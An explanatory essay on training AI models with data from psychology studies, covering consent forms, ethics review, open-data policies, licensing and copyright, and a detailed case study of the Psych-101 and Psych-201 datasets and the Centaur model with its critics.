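# Using Data from Academic Studies of People to Train AI Models

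## Consent, ethics review and open data before AI training

Human-subjects data are data that researchers obtain from or about living people in a study, such as choices, answers, recordings or test scores. Psychologists long kept such data to themselves. Over the past fifteen years or so, journals and funders have pushed them to publish the raw files, and researchers and companies have begun to pool such files to train AI models. Training is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the original study. In many cases, participants signed their consent forms and an ethics committee approved the study before anyone involved had this use in mind.

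### From the consent form to the repository

Ana, a hypothetical volunteer, signs up in the spring of 2022 for a twenty-minute experiment on risky decisions through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. She makes 100 choices, each between a sure £5 and a gamble, such as a 50% chance of £12 and otherwise nothing. The computer records each choice and how long she takes to make it. At the end she enters her age, gender and country.

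Before Ana sees any of this, an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, has read the plan. American universities call theirs an institutional review board, or IRB. The board weighs the risks to participants, which are minor here, mainly boredom, and checks what the researchers will tell them.

Consent means that a participant agrees to take part after the researchers have explained what will happen to her and her data. Older forms often promised that only the investigators and their associates would see the data. *Working with your IRB* (Shero and Hart, 2020) lists this wording among the phrases that can rule out open sharing altogether. Ana's form is newer and asks for broad consent, which is agreement to a range of future research uses before anyone knows what they are. Dalhousie University's *Data Sharing Consent Form*, a template for Canadian researchers, warns participants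 that an open repository puts no limits on use, that companies may profit from the data, that some users will not need approval from any ethics board, and that some of the methods they use may not exist yet. Ana reads a similar form, which doesn't mention AI, and ticks yes.

The lead researcher then deletes Ana's Prolific number and internet address and calls her participant 47. The data is now de-identified, meaning that names and other direct identifiers have been removed, though people may still be recognisable from what remains. If Ana is 71 and lives in Malta, the columns for age, gender and country greatly reduce the number of people participant 47 could be.

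Next the researcher uploads the file to the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free repository. This makes the researcher the depositor, the person or institution that places a dataset in an archive and sets the terms on which others may use it. (OSF stopped taking new projects in November 2026, but according to Harvard Medical School existing public ones will stay accessible, so Ana's file would still be there.) The terms take the form of a licence, and this researcher picks CC0, which gives up all copyright in the file. Whoever holds the rights in a dataset grants the licence. Ana is not a party to it, and it does not record what she agreed to.

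Anyone can now download the file, which makes it open access. Had the experiment recorded voices or diagnoses, the researcher might have preferred controlled access, under which an archive releases data only to approved applicants for approved purposes. Applicants normally sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what they may do with the data. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which records people whose speech is hard for machines to recognise, works this way. According to its *FAQ on using our data*, staff email the data users if a participant wants her recordings removed. This would not be possible with Ana's file, because open downloads leave no list of recipients.

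### Why psychologists began to publish raw data

Psychologists were supposed to share data on request, but mostly didn't. Wicherts and colleagues asked for the raw data behind 141 articles that four American Psychological Association journals had published in 2004. All the authors they contacted had signed an agreement to share their data with other researchers, but 73% did not share it, according to *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*.

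In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 published psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A larger programme, SCORE, has since tried the same across the social and behavioural sciences and replicated 49% of 164 papers. SCORE also checked whether analysts could get the original result by repeating the original analysis on the original data, a test that bears more directly on data sharing. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that analysts at least approximately reproduced the results of 91% of papers when the original team had shared both data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of that gap probably exists because careful researchers have less to fear from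 being checked and so are more willing to share. Analysts could not test most papers at all, because data were available for only 24% of the 600 that SCORE examined.

Journals encouraged data sharing before they required it. In 2014 the leading journal *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles with open data, and in 2024 it replaced the badge with a requirement. Its *Submission Guidelines* (2026) require authors to post their raw data, or the first anonymised digital version, in a public repository when they submit. Data should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". Editors grant exemptions case by case, and are more willing to do so to protect participants than to suit the authors. The guidelines also instruct authors to remove Prolific ID numbers and strongly encourage them to release the data under CC0. Smaller journals are adopting similar policies. Studia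 Psychologica's *Data Sharing Policy* (2026) has asked for public datasets with new submissions, wherever possible, since October.

Funders have also encouraged data sharing. The European Research Council, a large public funder, supports the FAIR principles, according to the Association for Psychological Science. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR dataset should have a permanent identifier, a known route of access, a standard format and a licence. It need not be open, and the council recommends repositories that keep unauthorised users out.

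This pressure has had a modest effect. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, randomly sampled 200 empirical articles that psychology journals published in 2022 and could open at least some raw data for 14% of them. The figure for 2014 to 2017 was about 2%.

The first benefit that advocates of sharing had in mind was checking results. An earlier survey by Hardwicke's group, *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, adds pooling individual participants' records across studies, and making discoveries by merging datasets and reanalysing them with new techniques. Someone who trains a model on Ana's choices can fairly claim to share that last aim. Practices that help a sceptical colleague, such as sharing a plain spreadsheet with a codebook and a permissive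 licence, also help a developer who wants to combine a hundred experiments into one training file.

### What training does with a dataset

An AI model is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one on Ana's data, a developer might turn each screen into a line of text that describes the two options and ends with the one she chose. Given the description, the model assigns a probability p to Ana's actual choice. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −ln p, which is small when p is high and large when p is low. For example, the penalty is 0.51 for p = 0.6 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next line. After millions of these steps, the model predicts choices well, including those of people whose data was not used in training.

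Developers usually do this in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a huge and varied body of data. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of psychology experiments. Training on Ana's spreadsheet slightly changes the model's parameters but doesn't store the spreadsheet itself. However, models sometimes retain particular records closely enough for an outsider to recover or detect them, which researchers call memorisation.

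A developer can want two different things from data about people. One is a model that imitates them. If Ana turns down gambles that would pay more on average, a good imitator predicts that she will turn them down. Researchers use the term "behavioural alignment" for the match between a model's responses and those of people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models of this sort. They predict choices in laboratory tasks, and their makers offer them as scientific instruments.

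The other aim is to make a model follow human values or instructions, which is what "alignment" usually means in AI. Developers typically show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. An assistant aligned in this sense should explain the odds to Ana clearly rather than copy her mistakes. Because "alignment" can refer to either aim, a volunteer whose consent form mentioned only "aligning AI with people" would not know which one she had agreed to.

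### Four questions to ask of any dataset

Whether a developer acted properly in training on human-subjects data depends on several questions that people tend to treat as one. The answers can easily differ, so it helps to ask each question separately.

1. What did the participants agree to? Forms differ enormously. Meyer (2018), in *Practical Tips for Ethical Data Sharing*, treats forms that were silent about sharing alongside forms that explicitly promised not to share, and the second kind is plainly the harder to get around. On AI the usual answer is silence. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, think it likely that few if any clinical consent forms mention training, and that some participants would be upset to learn of it.

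2. Who reviewed the new use? Often nobody did. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), researchers used a language model to assess de-identified therapy transcripts and concluded that they needed no ethics board, since they had no access to identifiers. (They trained nothing on the transcripts.) The legal test behind such exemptions varies by country. What the first board approved is a separate matter. Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *CANDOR*, who assembled 61 collections of speech recordings, point out that approval of an original study does not automatically authorise anyone to pool its data or release a model built from them.

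3. What did the licence or contract allow? A licence can be looser than the consent behind it. One of the collections in CANDOR carries an ordinary attribution licence, while its participants agreed only to the training of a speech recogniser. Nor will a stricter licence necessarily stop anyone. Creative Commons, the organisation that writes the standard open licences, holds that copyright law often permits AI training anyway, so that Creative Commons (2025) advises against restrictive licences as a defence. Its licences also leave privacy law untouched, according to Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023).

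4. What could leak? The dataset may expose people, and so may the model. Sample consent wording from the University of Kentucky warns that combining several de-identified datasets may raise the risk, because AI systems can find patterns across them. Very small groups are worse off still. Four of the collections that Muller and colleagues hold describe a single person each, and for such a person the country, illness, clinic, protocol and date together are enough for anyone with the clinic's patient list.

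### Is training just another analysis?

Many researchers would see nothing new in this, and they have a good argument. Suppose a psychologist downloads Ana's file and fits a textbook model in which a sum of money x is worth x^α to her, with α below 1 for people who avoid risk. The psychologist finds the α that makes Ana's recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −ln p, the penalty used in the training program. The AI developer adjusts billions of numbers instead of one or two, but is doing the same kind of statistics on the same file. Ana also agreed to research with methods that nobody had invented yet.

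Law and contracts lend this view some support. European copyright law, as quoted in Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026), defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. That sounds a lot like training, but it doesn't settle anything about consent. The Speech Accessibility Project's agreement, which covers the largest collection in CANDOR, goes further. It classes trained models as "Results" rather than "Data", provided they contain no more than a trivial portion of the recordings. Recipients may publish and sell such models, even after the agreement ends.

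Critics answer that the output matters more than the method. An ordinary study produces findings limited by its methods and sample, whereas training produces a working model that persists and that its owner can copy, sell and install anywhere. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran, 2026) draws this contrast for hospital records, but it also applies to academic studies of people.

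Training a model on a participant's data is also hard to undo. Removing one person's influence from a trained model generally means training it again, whereas a researcher can delete a participant's row and rerun a regression in seconds. Ethics offices have started to tell volunteers about this. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) offers the sentence "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn."

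These points are weaker in Ana's case than they seem. From the day the researcher posted her spreadsheet under CC0, anyone could copy it, companies were free to use it, and nobody could recall it. The points apply much more strongly to controlled data, where a contract limited copies and uses until somebody trained a model on the data and released it.

The objection that does apply to Ana concerns the purposes her data could serve. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, observe that older models needed data labelled for one task, so recordings of seizures were used for seizure detectors and hardly anything else. This protected participants, though no one had written it down as a rule. General-purpose models remove that protection, and Hanley and colleagues imagine a model built from old research recordings ending up in a product that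 monitors employees' stress. Similarly, choices between £5 and a gamble were of little use to anyone but researchers studying such choices, until they could be pooled with thousands of other people's answers to build a general predictor of human behaviour. How much this should worry Ana is debatable. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* concedes that such predictors could be misused but argues that the abstractness of laboratory tasks limits the danger. That seems right for gambles, but less obviously so for therapy sessions or political opinions.

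Contracts differ in how they treat trained models. Muller and colleagues compare the agreement that counts models as results with one from a single institution whose prohibition covers "any derived data" for any purpose. They read the second agreement as broad enough to cover a trained model, so they leave data under such terms out of the models they release unless they have written permission. Even under the first agreement, they test whether a model can reproduce its training recordings before they publish it, because a model that can may no longer qualify as a result.

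## Psych-101 and Centaur: 160 experiments turned into training data

In 2024 a group led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, released Psych-101, a dataset that pools data from 160 psychology experiments. The 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, an average of about 178 each. The group used these data to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what a person in an experiment will choose next.

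In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues say they chose experiments that had publicly available data on every trial and could be described in text without losing much. They also wanted to cover many areas, though most of the experiments concern learning and decisions. Participants chose between lotteries, played slot machines with hidden odds, memorised digits or forecast the weather from tarot cards. The group had run some of these studies itself and took the rest from other researchers, according to *The New York Times* (2025).

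### From spreadsheet to transcript

A language model reads text, so the group had to turn spreadsheets into prose. Ana's invented experiment can show the steps. Her first two choices might look like this in the file:

| participant | trial | sure | win | chance | choice | time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.5 | sure | 2140 |
| 47 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.4 | gamble | 3015 |

A member of the team writes out the instructions, keeping close to what participants saw, and then a sentence pattern for one trial, with gaps for the amounts and odds. Filling the gaps row by row gives a single document for Ana's whole session:

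```
You will choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble.
Press S for the sure amount or G for the gamble.

Sure amount: £5. Gamble: £12 with a 50% chance, otherwise £0.
You press <<S>>.
Sure amount: £5. Gamble: £20 with a 40% chance, otherwise £0.
You press <<G>>.
```

The transcript continues like this to trial 100. The marks "<<" and ">>" enclose what Ana did, and the text around them describes what she saw.

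Binz and colleagues transcribed each experiment by hand, which they say involved "quite a bit of reverse-engineering", and presumably used a script to fill in the numbers. They simplified some instructions and capped each transcript at roughly 32,768 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. The average participant takes up about 4,200 tokens. The transcripts follow no fixed template, but on the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they advise users to describe new experiments as button presses because most of the training data looks like that.

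Ana's response times, age and country are in the spreadsheet but not in the transcript. The group considers the shortage of personal details in Psych-101 a weakness, because a model that had people's ages, personality traits and social backgrounds could learn how individuals differ.

### Training on the responses alone

The group started from Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, the model reads Ana's transcript up to the first "<<" and predicts her response, and the training program applies the same penalty as before, −ln p. The model then reads her first choice before predicting her second, and by trial 100 it has read 99 of her choices. Words outside the marks carry no penalty, so the model isn't trained to write the instructions.

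Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would take a lot of hardware. The group used a cheaper method, QLoRA, which stores the original parameters in a compressed form, leaves them fixed and adds a small correction. Where Llama multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, Centaur computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the new tables, which training adjusts, and α scales the correction. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would hold 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the new tables add roughly 100 million numbers, or 0.15% of Llama's parameter count. A single pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor. With longer training, the model overfit, learning quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new data.

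Everything Centaur learned from the participants is stored in those added numbers, which the group publishes separately from Llama. The standard warning that nobody can withdraw data after training is therefore less absolute here. If a participant asked to withdraw, the group could delete their transcript and train again within a week, but it could not recall the copies that other people had already downloaded.

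### How well Centaur predicts people

For each experiment, the group trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. It compared Centaur with plain Llama and with 14 specialist models, most of them from the psychology literature and each suited to particular tasks. It then tried experiments that Psych-101 does not contain. These are the average penalties per response, so lower is better:

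| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known type of task, but with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's actual responses a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialist models. The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur did better than the specialists in all but one experiment, but a table in the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), shows the model slightly behind on two tasks.

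These are good results, but the comparison put the specialist models at a disadvantage. The group fitted each of them with one set of parameters for everybody, so a specialist model of gambling treats every new participant as the average person. Centaur can adjust its predictions based on the participant's earlier choices. The preprint reports a check on this for one large set of gambles and for choices between rewards at different delays. When the researchers gave Centaur each choice without the person's history, it only matched the specialist models. On those two tasks, at least, its lead seems to come from adapting to the person during the session.

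Centaur can also take the place of a human participant. In a slot-machine task in which it had to build on its own earlier answers, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time. Human participants had also predicted human players more accurately than the artificial one.

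Other researchers have since rebuilt Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that the rebuilt version scores 0.91 (lower is better) on the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from decks with different payoffs. The published Centaur scores 0.89, and Llama without training on the human data scores 0.99. Several smaller models also reach 0.91, which suggests that the human data matter more than model size on this task.

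### What the critics found

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur understands what the participants were doing. They made three altered versions of the transcripts from the four tasks on which it does best. One had no instructions, one kept only the marked responses, and one replaced the instructions with a false rule to answer J every time.

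Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false rule. Given only the responses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. They build on Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, in which Centaur still far outperformed the specialist models after crucial information was cut from the instructions.

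Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The specialist models are easy to beat on some of these tasks. In one, people accept or reject a tree for a garden, so pure guessing would score 0.69, where lower is better. The specialist model scored 0.91 in the preprint's table. The false rule is also an odd test, because the transcript goes on to show a person repeatedly breaking that rule, and a good predictor should expect them to keep breaking it. Centaur also did worse after each of these changes, so it was making some use of the text. The result with the bare responses is harder to explain away. It suggests Centaur can predict people's choices fairly well from their past answers alone, which fits the group's own check on gambles.

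Other critics tested Centaur on behaviour rather than prediction. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers called the model "absurd", according to a *Science* news story that the website Kritik Bakış reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) accepts that Centaur predicts well, but finds that the behaviour the model generates differs systematically from that of people.

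The Helmholtz group does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Live Science sent the group questions for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* and had no reply by publication. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101, contains the closest thing to an answer. On tasks new to Centaur, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average effect size of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This effect is small by the usual conventions, but it is evidence against the charge that Centaur learned only its training tasks, though it does not show that Centaur follows instructions.

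Bowers and colleagues criticize Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, but they call Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing language models. Researchers will probably keep using the dataset whatever happens to Centaur.

### What the participants agreed to

The *Nature* paper's account of data collection has one sentence on ethics, which states that ethics board approval was "obtained by the individual studies as required". The matching passage in the preprint has no such sentence. Neither passage mentions consent or any ethics review of the pooling itself. The words "as required" also allow for studies that had no approval because they needed none.

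Some of the source studies were published years before Meta released the first Llama in 2023. The weather task comes from a 2008 paper and the Iowa gambling data from a 2015 one, so nobody can have told those volunteers that Llama would be trained on their answers. Their consent forms may have allowed data sharing in general terms, ruled it out or not mentioned it.

Psych-101 does not show which. Its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, is run by the account marcelbinz and contains one data file of 859 megabytes, a small settings file and a readme of under three kilobytes. The readme is far too short to set out the consent terms of 160 experiments. Any consent forms that survive are presumably with the laboratories that ran the studies. Until someone collects them, the share of participants who agreed to any reuse is unknown.

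If a consent form did promise confidentiality, the depositor broke that promise by posting the data, before the Helmholtz group used it. A public file normally gives no hint of such a promise, so this is a fair defence of the compilers for any single dataset, but a weaker one for 160. If one consent form in fifty contained a promise not to share the data, the chance that at least one of 160 independent forms contained it would be about 96%. The compilers might have found any such promise by emailing each depositor.

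The privacy risk looks small for most of these people, since a list of button presses reveals little. But leaving out age and country protects them less than it seems to, because anyone can match a transcript to its rows in the original public file and read whatever personal details are there. A hundred choices between two options can form more than 10³⁰ sequences, so few people will share one unless they nearly always press the same key.

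The group checked Llama, as it was before fine-tuning, for signs that its training data had already included the experiments. The check used only the text before the first human choice and found no such signs. It did not test whether Centaur memorised individual sessions.

### Could the group relicense the data?

The group released the training transcripts under Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material if they pass on the licence and its notices. The transcripts of the other 10% of participants are in a repository that users can enter only after accepting its conditions. Their Creative Commons licence, CC BY-ND 4.0, forbids sharing altered versions. Stricter terms make sense for a test set, because a test is of little use once developers have trained models on the answers.

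The group could validly license data under Apache 2.0 only where it had the right to do so. It could presumably choose the terms for its own studies. For other people's studies, the terms depended on what the depositors had allowed, and the group's selection rule required the data to be public but did not require an open licence. A public file can still carry restrictions or have no licence at all. The paper's account of data collection does not give the source licences, so anyone who wants to know whether Apache 2.0 was a legitimate choice has to check them file by file.

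Creative Commons has published guidance on what each of its licence terms would require of someone training a model. It describes the guidance as a cautious reading that probably goes further than the law demands. The guidance does not cover CC0, which sets no conditions.

| Term | What a cautious developer would do |
|---|---|
| CC0 (rights given up) | Nothing in particular |
| BY (attribution) | Credit the source, for example with a link to the dataset |
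| SA (share-alike) | Release a publicly shared model under the same licence |
| NC (non-commercial) | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |
| ND (no derivatives) | Leave the material out of the training data |

The legal analysis accompanying this advice is much less restrictive. Where copyright law requires permission at all, the BY, SA and ND conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, whereas NC applies to every use. On this view, a laboratory could train a model on the Psych-101 test set without breaching its licence, so long as it shared neither the data nor any adaptation of them.

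Releasing Psych-101, by contrast, was public sharing. It is less clear whether the transcripts count as adaptations. According to Creative Commons' *Content mining*, an analysis based on mined material is not an adaptation, but a modified version of the original dataset may be. A transcript that keeps every choice in order and changes only the surrounding wording looks a lot like a modified version.

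If Psych-101 is an adaptation of its sources, a source under CC0 poses no problem, and one under CC BY mainly requires credit. Share-alike sources are harder to accommodate because, as Szkalej and Senftleben explain in *Share Alike and ML*, adaptations must carry the same or a compatible licence, and Creative Commons does not list Apache 2.0 as compatible. Non-commercial terms, which the TalkBank archives of recorded speech use, would conflict with Apache's permission to sell. A no-derivatives source could not be included in Psych-101.

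### Does anyone own a choice?

All of this matters only if the law protects the data. Copyright probably does not protect participants' bare choices, such as participant 47 taking the £5, because they are facts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a dispute over a telephone directory, that nobody can own facts, however hard they worked to gather them. Copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of facts, and European law makes a similar distinction.

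The instructions are different because somebody composed them, and Psych-101 reproduces them as closely as possible. The experimenters therefore have the strongest copyright claims in the dataset, but Centaur isn't trained to predict their words. It is trained to predict the participants' responses, which have the least protection.

A 1996 EU directive created a separate database right. Under it, a maker who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can object when others extract or reuse a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years and generally covers only makers based in the EU, so an American laboratory's file would usually fall outside it. A European laboratory's file might not qualify either, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, does not count. It is unclear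 whether an experimenter creates Ana's choices or collects them.

Where copyright or the database right applies, a 2019 directive makes exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations may copy and extract material to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and a contract cannot override this permission. Everyone else may also mine material to which they have lawful access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Uses covered by these exceptions need no permission, and Creative Commons accepts that its licence conditions do not apply to them.

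The exceptions probably cover Helmholtz Munich's training of Centaur. They do not obviously cover its publication of Psych-101, because they allow copying and extraction but not public release. To publish the dataset, the group needed either permission from the depositors or data that nobody owned.

American law has no such list of exceptions and relies on fair use, which may permit training if a court finds it "transformative", according to ERCIM News. The same article warns that legal uncertainty could make researchers less willing to share data openly.

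None of these rules depends on what the participants agreed to. The researcher who put Ana's file under CC0 gave up only their own claims to it, and could not waive Ana's rights under privacy law or any promise made to her on the consent form.

Psych-101 shows how little a licence has to do with consent. Two people could have signed the same form for the same experiment, with one person's transcript ending up in the 90% that any company may now train on and sell, and the other's in the 10% that, on the cautious reading, nobody should train on.

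## Psych-201 and its unpublished studies

The Helmholtz group asked other researchers to collect much of the data for Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. It posted a call on social media inviting them to turn experiments into transcripts and submit these to a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. On the repository's front page, *Psych-201*, the group set a target of 100 million choices from nearly a million participants, ten times the size of Psych-101. It also promised that every contributor would be eligible for co-authorship of the resulting paper.

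Psych-201 fell well short of the target but is still large. Binz and colleagues, who described it in a May 2026 paper, count 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, 3.5 times as many people as in Psych-101. Psych-201 includes the Psych-101 experiments, so about 148,000 of the participants are new. The paper has nearly 80 authors, most at universities and research institutes and one at Google DeepMind.

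Academic careers depend on publications, so co-authorship gave researchers a strong incentive to contribute datasets, but no reason to withhold one with a doubtful consent form.

The paper's main finding is that post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant, made models worse at predicting what participants did. Binz and colleagues express the decline as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The decline averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These effects are slight, but nearly every comparison showed a decline, and it has grown in newer models. In Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, it rose from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.16 in version 3.5. Binz and colleagues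 suspect that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people bring to reasoning tasks.

### What contributors had to supply

Each contributor created a folder with the transcripts, the program that produced them and a readme file. The readme had to cite the paper and link to the original data. If the study had no paper or preprint, the contributor had to add a longer description of the experiment and a statement on IRB approval.

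Contributors to Psych-201 did not have to say anything about ethics approval if they had a preprint, even though a preprint is a manuscript posted before any journal has accepted it. At least two entries in the final study list cite only a preprint. An ethics board's approval also does not show what the participants agreed to.

The other requirements concerned the form of the data. An experiment had to involve human subjects, include every trial in its original order and be possible to put into words with little loss of information. Binz and colleagues describe the review as "lightweight" and aimed at obvious formatting and implementation bugs. Contributors did not have to say what the participants had agreed to or which licence covered the source data, and they did not need to have run the experiment themselves. The study list includes the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving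 car should spare, and that study's lead author is not a co-author of the Psych-201 paper.

The Psych-201 paper contains no statement on ethics approval, consent or source licences. The paper on Psych-101 had no sentence on ethics until the *Nature* version, which has one, so a journal may yet get a similar statement added for Psych-201.

The licence is also less clear than it was for Psych-101. The group held out 10% of each study's participants, up to 100 per study, as a test set and released it under the same no-derivatives licence as before, again behind a page of conditions. In a study of 2,000 people, the other 1,900 go into the training data. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-201 is publicly available, but they name no licence for the training data. The account marcelbinz released the Psych-101 training data under Apache 2.0, so users may assume, without confirmation, that the same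 terms apply here.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which also trains on data from many sources, handles this differently. It states that each dataset remains subject to its upstream licence and access terms. This makes clear that pooling the data did not cancel those terms, though readers still have to look them up for each dataset.

The gaps matter more as more researchers use the data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* already tests its models on 18 experiments from a subset called Psych-201-RT. Psych-201's method of collecting data is also spreading. In *Call for contributions*, Tikhomirova (2026), who also co-wrote the Psych-201 paper, invited researchers to add language experiments to PsychLing-101, a shared repository for ordinary analysis and for evaluating language models.

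### Four studies without a paper

The study list has about 110 entries besides those from Psych-101, and four of them have the word "unpublished" in their names:

- `hellmann_unpublished_brightness`, in which people judged brightness
- `pirrone_unpublished_food`, on choices between foods
- `pirrone_unpublished_lottery`, on choices between lotteries
- `rausch_unpublished_replication`, which repeats a reasoning study

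None of the four unpublished studies has a citation. Four other entries also lack one, but their names include a year, as in `christian2025resolving`, so the compilers may have left out the references. The paper gives no later publication for any of the unpublished studies. It would not be easy to match a new article to one of them, since the list provides only a label, a field and a few words on the task.

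Journals normally require authors to name the ethics board that approved a study and to confirm that participants consented. Many also ask them to state where the data are and who may use them. The published article gives the study a title, a date and an author responsible for it. A participant, or anyone who doubts the result, can find the article and write to the author, and the journal can print a correction.

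The repository's rules replace only part of this. If contributors followed them, the readme for each of the four studies contains a statement on IRB approval. But a volunteer who chose between foods in a study by Pirrone could not tell from the study list whether her session is in the dataset. She would have to know that Psych-201 exists and then find the right folder on GitHub.

The Psych-101 data were already public when the Helmholtz group pooled them, but a study without a paper may never have had public data. In that case, the contributor and the compilers first disclose the data by adding the transcript to Psych-201, and they share responsibility for doing so.

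These four studies are better placed than most of the collection because the people who submitted them can probably consult their own consent forms. Hellmann, Pirrone and Rausch are all surnames of the paper's co-authors, so the submitters probably ran the experiments themselves, whereas a contributor who transcribes someone else's public file usually can't check the forms. The tasks are also fairly innocuous, though food choices can hint at a diet or an illness. Publishing the four readmes alongside the paper would have answered most of the questions about these studies.

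### Why unpublished data are worth having

Journals prefer striking results, which makes the published record a biased sample of what researchers have found. Suppose 20 laboratories each test whether printing a gamble in red makes people more likely to take it, by showing it in red to 100 people and in black to another 100. Suppose too that half of all people take the gamble whatever its colour. On average, one laboratory in 20 will still find a gap of 14 percentage points or more by chance, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If only that laboratory publishes its data, a model trained on public data will learn that colour matters. Pooling all 20 studies would typically shrink the gap to a percentage point or two.

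Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports replication rates similar to psychology's in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Null results and failed replications would help to correct a training set drawn from the published record, but four entries in 110 will not correct much. The list also doesn't give the result of Rausch's replication.

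Unpublished work could also add variety, which seems to help these models more than quantity does. The small foundation models were trained on growing portions of Psych-101, and each doubling of the data helped the largest model less than the one before, lowering its average penalty by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. On the 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without such training. More people doing the same tasks would therefore add little, but unusual experiments might add a lot. The four unpublished studies don't look unusual, since the list already contains another brightness task and several sets of lotteries.

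Unpublished studies are most clearly useful for testing, since a language model may predict a published experiment's result correctly just because it has read the paper. To build a test that could detect this, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with a total of 105,165 participants, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others do not, and everyone answers the same question. The effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

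Hewitt and colleagues described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, showed it the same messages and questions, and asked how each person would answer. They then calculated the effects from its answers as if real people had given them. Across 476 effects, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and they were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

The correlation also stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. If the model had only been recalling published results, it should have done much worse on these studies, so this is good evidence that it was forecasting. Only studies still unpublished at the cutoff could have provided this evidence.

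The forecasts are seriously flawed, however, in that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in commenting on the version that later appeared in *Nature*. Correlation does not measure this error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still a perfect 1. Bickley also reports that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples, and that the method has a worrying use. GPT-4 may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages, but it could help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

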